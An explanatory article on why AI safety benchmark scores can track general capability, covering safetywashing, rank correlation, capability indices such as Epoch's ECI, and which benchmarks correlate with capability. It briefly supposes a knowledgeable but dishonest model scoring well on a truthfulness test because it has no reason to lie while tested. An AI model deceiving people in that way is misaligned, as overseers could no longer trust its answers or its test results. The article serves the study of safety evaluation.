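# Comparing AI developers on safety when safety benchmarks track general capability

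## Why a safety score can mislead about the developer

A safety benchmark is a standardised test of how well an AI model avoids causing harm. In some benchmarks, researchers ask for dangerous help and count the refusals. Others test for social bias, false statements, or obedience to instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety scores when they release models, and outsiders use the scores to compare the companies. But many of these scores depend partly on general capability, the broad ability that makes a model do well on most knowledge, reasoning and coding tests. A ranking of developers by safety score may therefore show little more than who trained the most capable model, and the company at the top is not necessarily the one that cares most about safety.

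### From a score to a company's culture

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A safety benchmark has the same parts. The phenomenon might be harmlessness, the task might be a few hundred harmful requests, and the metric might be the share that the model refuses.

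A program sends each benchmark item to the model, records the reply and passes it to a scorer, which can be a simple rule, a second language model or a person. The benchmark score is the average of the resulting marks. Exact matching is the most common scoring method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while 17.1% used a language model as judge. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of replies that passed or failed, which does not show how serious each failure was.

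Judging a developer by its model's safety score involves three inferences: from the score to a property of the model, from that property to the developer's safety effort, and from that effort to the organisation's culture. Safety effort means the work a developer does to make its models safer than greater capability alone would make them. Culture means the habits and priorities that determine what the organisation does when caution and speed conflict.

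A score can fail to reflect the property it is named for. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

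Even a sound measurement of a safety property doesn't show how the model came to have it. A model may give truthful answers because its developer trained it to be honest, or because it was trained on more text and retained more of it. The difference matters a great deal to someone judging the developer, though it may not matter to a customer choosing a model to deploy. Wang and colleagues, drawing on the theory of testing, point out that a score can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use, so the same score can be good evidence about a model and poor evidence about its developer. The inference from a developer's safety effort to its culture is weaker still. A company may do careful safety work because a regulator or a large customer demands it, and a benchmark score can't distinguish that company from one whose staff would have done the work anyway.

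### Equal effort, unequal scores

Alder and Birch are two invented developers, and Birch has trained the more capable model. Each assigns the same number of people to safety for the same length of time, and that work adds 8 points to its model's score on any safety benchmark.

Both models now take a truthfulness test, with questions on which many people hold false beliefs. Truthful answers require factual knowledge, and Birch's model has more of it. Without safety work, Birch's model would have scored 74% and Alder's 62%. Safety work added 8 points to each, bringing the scores to 82% and 70%, so Birch's 12-point lead comes entirely from capability. If Alder had doubled its effort and gained 16 points instead of 8, its model would still have come second, with 78%.

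A test of hazardous knowledge reverses the ranking. Its questions cover facts useful for making chemical weapons, and correct answers lower the score, so a higher score is safer. Without safety work, Birch's model would have scored 45% and Alder's 60%, because Birch's knows more chemistry. The 8 points from safety work raise the scores to 53% and 68%. Alder now looks more careful by 15 points, although neither developer has changed how it works.

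General capability is a confounder in both comparisons, meaning a third factor that influences the quantities being compared and so makes their relation misleading. Bean and colleagues describe the same problem within single benchmarks. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular structured format, which is hard for some models, and complicated instructions can lower the scores of weaker models in particular. When a test requires world knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, they recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. Adjusting safety scores for general capability applies the same remedy to whole models.

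### The arrow that matters

The problem is easier to see in a causal diagram with four parts: developer resources, general capability, safety effort and benchmark score. An arrow runs from one part to another if changing the first would change the second.

A developer's resources affect both the general capability of its models and its safety effort. Money buys computing power, data and engineers, which raise capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models without chat training rank in almost the same order by training computation as by capability. Money also pays for safety researchers and for testers who try to break the model before release. General capability and safety effort both affect the benchmark score.

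Someone comparing developers on safety wants to know how much their safety work affects their benchmark scores. Raw scores also reflect developers' resources, which pay for both safety work and the capability that raises scores. Suppose the richest developer has both the largest safety team and the most capable model, but its safety team achieves nothing. On a benchmark where more capable models score higher, scores across the industry would still rise with the size of the safety team. Comparing models of equal capability removes this effect of resources, because differences in capability can no longer explain the remaining differences in score.

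The diagram is a simplification, since safety effort may also affect capability. Ren and colleagues observe that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model towards human preferences may make it more capable. Outsiders can measure a model's capability and its safety score, but they rarely see the safety effort. They have to infer it from the part of the score that capability doesn't explain, which may also reflect other factors.

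### Rank correlation with five models

Before adjusting scores, we need to know whether a benchmark depends on capability. The usual check is a rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, which compares the order of the models on one measure with their order on another and ignores how far apart their scores are. Here are five made-up models, with ranks in brackets and 1 as the highest. On both safety tests, a higher score means a safer model.

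| Model | Capability score | Truthful answers | Hazardous questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1 (5) | 48% (4) | 71% (1) |
| B | −0.8 (4) | 45% (5) | 66% (2) |
| C | 0.3 (3) | 60% (3) | 52% (4) |
| D | 1.1 (2) | 81% (1) | 58% (3) |
| E | 4.6 (1) | 79% (2) | 33% (5) |

With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6S / (n × (n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For truthful answers, the squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For hazardous questions, S is 38 and the correlation is −0.9. The correlation ranges from 1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that a model's place in one order gives little indication of its place in the other.

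Ranks suit this purpose because capability scores have no natural unit. Model E is far ahead of the rest, and an ordinary correlation would depend heavily on that one gap, while a rank correlation uses only the fact that E ranks first. But ranks don't show how large the differences are. A benchmark could have a rank correlation of 1 with capability even if its best and worst models were half a point apart, a lead too small to be of much use in advertising.

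Five models are also far too few for a firm conclusion. If the truthfulness scores were shuffled at random among the five models, 8 of the 120 possible orders, or one in 15, would give a correlation of 0.8 or more. Wang and colleagues met this problem with real models. Across seven of them, resistance to harmful tasks on one benchmark and correct recognition of harmless records on another had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they expanded the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the seven-model subsets they drew at random from those 18 had a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5.

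### Knowing and tending

Whether a safety benchmark rises with capability depends partly on whether it measures a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Knowledge is a form of capability. A model may be able to recognise flattery in a written dialogue and still flatter its own users.

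In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. Its allocations are unfair or inefficient, although it could produce better ones. They add that more capability never lowers a score, at least in the standard models of testing, whereas a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. One of their test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is correct because it has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10.

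Tests of propensity often measure capability too. A model may behave badly in a difficult scenario because it misunderstands the scenario, even if it has no bad tendency. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this confusion of propensity with capability as one of the faults of current practice. They wrote deliberately easy questions for their own tests so that ability would not determine the results.

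Knowing that a benchmark tests propensity rather than knowledge is not enough to predict how its scores will change as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do better on a test of moral knowledge but worse on two tests of behaviour, and they warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity without measuring the correlation. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would do with dangerous tools under pressure, reports instead that safety propensity is largely independent of general capability.

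### Where "safetywashing" came from

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" on 1 July 2022 in *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He modelled it on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. His example was Chevron, which by his account spends little on a small butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertising it. He expected the incentive to exaggerate safety in the same way to grow as AI safety attracted more money and attention. He thought it was already at work in a start-up that described training models to operate other software as the safest path to general intelligence. The term may be older, since a commenter recalled hearing "safety-washing" often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

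The word "safetywashing" was first used for almost any exaggerated claim to be safe, which left room for argument about who deserved it. Ren and colleagues gave it a narrower, measurable meaning, which is presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They test for this with the capability correlation, which is the rank correlation across models between a general capability score and a safety benchmark score. Each model has a single capability score, computed from several capability benchmarks, and the safety score is oriented so that higher is safer. If the correlation is high, a developer could raise its safety score just by training a stronger model. They concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were open to this.

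A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability depends on the benchmark and the panel of models tested, and it cannot reveal a developer's motives. Ren and colleagues describe companies that report capability-linked safety scores for publicity, but they also describe a more innocent case, in which people assume work is safety research because a safety team produced it. They also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

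A fair comparison of developers therefore takes several steps, each of which uses the result of the one before:

1. Measure capability, by giving every model in the panel a capability score.
2. Test the safety benchmarks, by computing the capability correlation of each.
3. Adjust, by subtracting from each model's safety score the score expected of a model with its capability. The remainder is the adjusted score, or residual.
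4. Compare developers by their typical adjusted scores. The gap between them is the developer difference. The within-developer slope, which describes how safety scores change with capability among the models of one developer, serves as a check.
5. Interpret the difference that remains, which may have causes other than safety effort.

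## Choosing a measure of general capability

Analysts can build a capability score from a dozen tests, use training compute as a stand-in, run two knowledge tests themselves, or take values from a published index. Any part of capability that the score misses still affects the safety comparison, where it can be mistaken for safety effort.

### The first principal component of twelve tests

Ren and colleagues begin with two tables, one for 26 chat models, which are trained to converse, and one for 27 base models, which are not. Each table has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. The twelve benchmarks cover common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA), logic and school science (LogiQA and ARC Challenge), general and medical knowledge (MMLU and MedQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks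 (BBH).

They then standardise each column, subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Without this step, a test with scores from 10% to 90% would outweigh one with scores from 60% to 80%.

Principal component analysis condenses the standardised columns into fewer numbers. With only two tests, each model is a point on a graph. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out, and a model's capability score is its position along that line. Twelve tests work the same way in twelve dimensions. The calculation finds one weight w for each test, and the score is a weighted sum of the model's standardised results z:

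capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across the panel, among all those whose squared weights add up to 1.

A single score can replace twelve benchmark scores only if the benchmarks largely agree. In Ren and colleagues' data, the first principal component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be (1 + 11r)/12. The average correlation for chat models was 0.675, which gives 70.2%, close to the share they found. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would be about 8%.

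The scores run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, with Llama-3 8B Instruct at 1.10. Zero is the panel average. If the twelve weights are about equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every test scores about 3.5, so Mixtral's score corresponds to being roughly 1.4 standard deviations above average on every test.

With this method, nobody chooses the weights, and anyone with the table can recompute the scores. But it requires a result for every model on every test, and the scores have meaning only within one panel. Adding ten stronger models to the panel would lower every other model's score, even though those models hadn't changed.

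### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no published figure existed, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

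Compute doesn't depend on any test, so it can't reach a ceiling or include a safety property by accident. Ren and colleagues had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models they studied and used those figures as a second check on each safety benchmark.

Outsiders can't repeat this for the closed frontier models of 2026, because developers generally don't publish parameter or token counts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, than for open models, according to the discussion under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

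Even complete figures for training compute would be a misleading measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 131 on Epoch AI's capability index and the older Falcon-180B scores 112, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Falcon has 6.7 times as many parameters, so Gemma took less compute to train unless Google used at least 6.7 times as much text.

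In late November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing developers by perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and depends on how each developer divides text into tokens. The published figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training. An analyst who used perplexity as the capability score would therefore treat the two models as near equals, although Epoch AI's index puts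 them 27 points apart.

### Two knowledge tests under one protocol

Wang and colleagues used a cheaper measure of general capability in their July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks. They gave each model the same 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They used the same software and instructions for every model. They then averaged each model's two standardised results to get its capability score.

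They first used the scores that developers publish, but these did worse than the scores they later measured themselves on a check they had planned. The check was a principal component analysis of the two knowledge tests and three safety benchmarks, and it required MMLU to have a loading (its correlation with the component) of at least 0.6. The loading was 0.42 with the published scores and 0.74 with their own measurements, probably because developers test in different ways. One may show the model worked examples first, while another may let it reason at length, and such differences add noise unrelated to ability.

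Settings have become more important now that users can choose how long models reason. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on one widely cited index in late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting, but at the next setting down it tied with its rivals at 62. A protocol therefore has to fix the reasoning setting as well as the questions, and ideally use the same setting for the safety tests.

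MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, two short tests, are precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they can't reliably order two models whose scores are close. Wang and colleagues put the typical standard error of a model's score on MMLU at 1.6 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation between models of 8.7 points. For GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 3.3 and 18.2 points.

The more serious weakness is that both tests measure static knowledge and leave out tool use and planning. Wang and colleagues compared the composite with success on τ²-bench, where a model handles retail customer-service requests over several turns. The rank correlation across 20 models was 0.60, which suggests that the composite accounts for about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in the models' τ²-bench ranks. A safety benchmark that runs the model as an agent may depend on the skills the composite leaves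 out. The team also piloted a test of calling software functions but found that it rewarded strict syntax.

### An index that links easy and hard tests

No single test suits both the models of 2023 and those of 2026, since most of the old ones score near zero on a test hard enough for the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, borrows the idea from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

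The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

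Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have taken different tests. Suppose an old model has taken only easy tests, a new one only hard tests, and a third some of both. The third model's results show how much harder the hard tests are, which places the old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

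The table gives values from Epoch AI's list as of about 1 September 2026. It also gives Ren and colleagues' score for the closest version of the same model, if they published one.

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval | Ren and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | – |
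| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 122.6 | 117.3–125.6 | 4.58 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI | 121.2 | 114.4–123.5 | 4.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 116.3 | 108.7–119.3 | 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 111.8 | 103.8–115.7 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute | 103.9 | 94.9–110.3 | 0.54 |
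| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 | −1.86 |
| Gemma 2B | Google DeepMind | 93.4 | 82.6–100.3 | −4.07 |

The two methods rank the seven older models in the same order except that they swap the top two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96. The choice of method hardly affects the ranking for a panel with such a wide range of ability. Frontier models are harder to rank, since the intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely.

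The top scores have risen since then. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores for older models also change. Lee gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 161.1 in the September list. Epoch AI explains that it refits all the data together, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. Anyone who uses the index in a safety comparison should therefore keep a dated copy.

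The ECI is the most practical choice for a panel of closed 2026 models because it covers most of them and needs no new testing. It relies partly on developers' own results, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. It warns that some developers train towards particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If the index overrated those models, their safety scores would look too low for their capability on any benchmark where scores rise with capability. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and some Google DeepMind safety researchers helped write it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product that Epoch AI controls.

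### A second dimension that separates developers

Using a single capability score means assuming that models differ mainly in one way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this with a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its listed weights were positive, as one would expect of general capability.

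The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of operating computers and doing office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. According to the post, Anthropic's focus on agentic coding may have produced this pattern.

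This borderline evidence matters because the component coincides with the developer. If a safety benchmark requires models to operate software, two models with the same ECI may differ in that skill because their developers trained for different things. That difference in skill then becomes part of the measured safety difference between the developers. Lee's newer figures are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record, but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. For an agentic safety benchmark, an analyst can repeat the comparison with the software engineering index and check whether the difference between developers remains.

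Researchers disagree about how many dimensions capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other only one. The answer depends partly on which models are tested. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes, and this raises the correlations between benchmarks. A single score is therefore likely to describe a set of models spanning several years better than it describes this year's leading models.

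### When the capability tests are saturated

A test is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By its formula, on a test with difficulty 120 and slope 0.15, a model at ECI 120 should score 50% and one at 130 should score 82%. Models at 150 and 160 should score 98.9% and 99.8%. The same ten-point difference in ECI produces a gap of 32 percentage points in the first pair but less than one in the second, where the standard error for the model at 150 is about 0.7 points on a test of 198 questions.

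Saturation defeats the purpose of the adjustment. If Alder's and Birch's models both scored 99% on the capability test, an analyst would treat them as equally capable, and Birch's 12-point lead in truthfulness would remain unchanged. Standardising the scores makes the problem worse, because it gives the tiny differences on a saturated test, which are mostly noise, as much weight as the large differences on a useful one.

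Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed GPQA-Diamond, one of the two tests in Wang and colleagues' composite, from its Intelligence Index in September 2026 because it was saturated. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, covers three versions of the index that appeared within about a week. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on the first and by 57 to 55 on the second, which dropped GPQA-Diamond and added new tests. They tied at 53 on the third, which added two more tests. Saturation was less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' panel, since its models dated from 2024 and 2025 and their published GPQA scores ranged from 28% to 77%. A panel of 2026 frontier models needs harder tests, preferably ones on which most of the models score between 10% and 90%.

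### When the capability score already contains safety

A capability score can also include the property the analyst wants to isolate. Suppose the score is the average of four standardised tests, one of which measures honesty. A developer's honesty training raises its model's results by one standard deviation on both that test and a separate safety benchmark, so the capability score rises by 0.25. If the expected safety score rises by 0.8 for each unit of capability, the adjustment subtracts 0.2, which removes a fifth of the real safety improvement. Including a hallucination test in the capability score carries this risk, because results can improve either when a model has more knowledge or when it expresses uncertainty instead of guessing.

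Refusals can also distort a model's capability score. Claude Fable 5 has filters for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that sometimes block ordinary test questions, and a blocked request may go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators using the API can either let the older model answer or count the refusal as a failure. Letting the older model answer produces a score for a mixture of two models, while counting refusals as failures makes a safeguard look like a lack of ability. If Fable 5 could have solved 60% of the blocked tasks, counting them as failures would lower its score by about 5 points, roughly its lead over GPT-5.5 at the time. On a safety benchmark where scores rise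 with capability, the model would then look safer for its level of capability than it really is, partly because its filters had lowered its capability score.

Analysts can avoid much of this by leaving tests of honesty, refusal and harmful behaviour out of the capability score, and by reporting blocked questions separately from wrong answers. Three of the five measures in Wang and colleagues' five-measure analysis were safety benchmarks, so it would have made a poor capability score. They used it only as a check, and adjusted for the average of the two knowledge tests instead.

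## Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Once every model has a capability score, an analyst can check which safety benchmarks correlate with it. Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 and found a high correlation for about half of the benchmarks they examined. Their main analysis covers only open models released up to early 2024, such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. They left out closed models partly because some tests require the probability a model gives to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain from a closed model. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored well above all the open models on the capability tests, so even the strongest models of 2024 lie outside the range the study covers.

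### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues give their correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812. For comparison, they cite the math scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, which correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They argue that a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They call correlations below 40% low.

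A safety benchmark can exceed the 67.5% average fairly easily, because that average comes from correlating single tests with each other, while the capability correlation compares a safety test with a composite of twelve tests, which contains less noise. A stricter comparison uses each of the twelve tests' correlation with the composite. These correlations range from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA, and the safety benchmarks with high capability correlations fall within the same range.

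| Benchmark | Used as a test of | Chat models | Base models | Training compute (chat models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Moral understanding | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading text | 81.5% | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Truthfulness | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
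| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Social bias | 76.8% | 83.6% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% | – | 61.5% |

The first two columns of figures show the correlation with the capability score, and the last shows the correlation with training compute. For chat models, the two correlations differ by at most five points, so a developer could expect to score higher on these benchmarks by using more training compute.

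Some of these benchmarks also serve as capability tests. GPQA's difficult science questions were meant for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. But a model's GPQA score is just the share of questions it answers correctly, so Wang and colleagues could use the same questions as half of their capability measure. In Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Ren and colleagues treat the resulting ratings as a measure of alignment, while *PropensityBench* uses them to measure general capability.

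All these figures are uncertain because they come from only 26 chat models. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around TruthfulQA's 81% is roughly 61% to 91%. The real uncertainty is greater, because eight of the models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, and models from one family tend to resemble each other. Even so, the highest correlations are clearly above the 40% line, though the exact order of the benchmarks in the table is much less certain.

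### Why a stronger model does better

TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick the one true answer from a list. For example, a question might be whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has learned from more medical text is more likely to know that it doesn't, even if nobody trained the model to be honest. Ren and colleagues discuss the distinction between truthfulness, which means that a statement matches the world, and honesty, which means that it matches what the speaker believes. A perfectly honest model with false beliefs would do badly on TruthfulQA, while a knowledgeable but dishonest model could do well if it had no reason to lie during the test.

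ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms. An item might describe someone who promised to feed a neighbour's cat and then went away for the weekend, and ask whether this was wrong. To answer, the model has to understand the story and know how most people would judge it. Models get better at both as their language skills improve and they train on more text, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model would behave if it had made the promise itself. The correlation with general capability varies between parts of the benchmark, from 38.8% for questions about duties to 75.0% for questions about which outcome is better for people.

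BBQ has both ambiguous and disambiguated questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous one: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, and a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. In a disambiguated question, the passage contains the answer. If the passage also included the fact that Maria lifts twice as much as John, the correct answer would be Maria, and a model would mainly need to read carefully. The correlation with capability is 76.8% for the disambiguated questions and slightly negative for the ambiguous ones.

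BBQ includes disambiguated questions as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other prominent developers nevertheless reported results on the disambiguated questions as safety metrics. A developer that did so could present better reading comprehension as a reduction in bias.

Adversarial tests can still correlate with general capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older set of language tests, and adds typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences to mislead the model. Its capability correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original GLUE questions. ANLI contains items chosen because they fooled the best models of the time, but for later models they seem to be mostly hard reading questions.

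### The benchmarks with low correlations

Most of the bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability. The correlation was 28.5% for CrowS-Pairs, which tests for common American stereotypes. It was 33.2% for Discrim-Eval, which tests whether a model's decisions on matters such as who should get a loan or an organ transplant vary with age, gender and race. Greater knowledge gives a model no obvious advantage on Discrim-Eval, since the score depends on whether it treats similar people alike.

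RuLES, a test of rule-following, had correlations with general capability of 41.6% on its simple scenarios, 23.5% when the user made unrelated requests and 16.1% when the user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also had a low correlation (20.1%) when Ren and colleagues measured the calibration error directly, but not when they used the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy.

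A low correlation is weaker evidence than a high one. By the approximation used above, the 95% interval around CrowS-Pairs' 28.5% correlation with capability runs from about −13% to 61%, so the results from these 26 models don't rule out a fairly strong link.

A low correlation with capability also does not show that a benchmark measures safety well. Random safety scores would have a correlation near zero, and they would be worthless. A sound benchmark should also agree with other measures of the same property, and many safety benchmarks do not. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for recognising unsafe content often correlated weakly or even negatively with others that shared their label. Weak agreement may simply reflect the fact that a label like "bias" covers several different things. But a benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other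 benchmarks better than its subject did. Two benchmarks that use a language model as judge may rank models similarly partly because they share that method.

### Different metrics within one benchmark

A benchmark's capability correlation can also depend on how researchers turn the replies into a score. Wang and colleagues showed this with R-Judge, in which a model labels records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. They scored the same verdicts in three ways and compared the results with two knowledge tests across 20 models from 2024 and 2025:

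| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official metric | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

Two weak models show why the figures differ so much. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo have similar published GPQA scores, 30% and 28%. Llama labelled nearly every record unsafe, so it got only 4% of the safe records right, and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it caught practically all the unsafe ones. Mistral Nemo labelled 80% of the safe records correctly but caught only about 46% of the unsafe ones. Their specificity differs mostly because Llama labels records unsafe much more readily. Balanced accuracy largely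 cancels out that tendency and measures how well a model tells the two kinds of record apart, which stronger models tend to do better.

An analyst could call R-Judge a capability test or a test of something else, depending on the metric. Specificity's low correlation with capability is not a reason to prefer it, since a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score. The correlation also depended on which models were included. Across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU.

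The version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers shows a similar pattern. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Among chat models, the share of truthful answers had a correlation of only 32.8% with capability, because any model can say "I have no comment," which counts as truthful. The correlation rose to 72.9% when they multiplied this score by the share of answers that were informative, because answering both truthfully and informatively takes knowledge.

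### Correlation and slope

A high correlation matters less if the scores hardly change. In one diagram, Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, but they never define "slope" in their methods section. A commenter on their forum post about the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked what the term meant.

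The commenter assumed that it meant the slope of the regression line, the straight line that best fits the scores. For an ordinary correlation r, that slope is

slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

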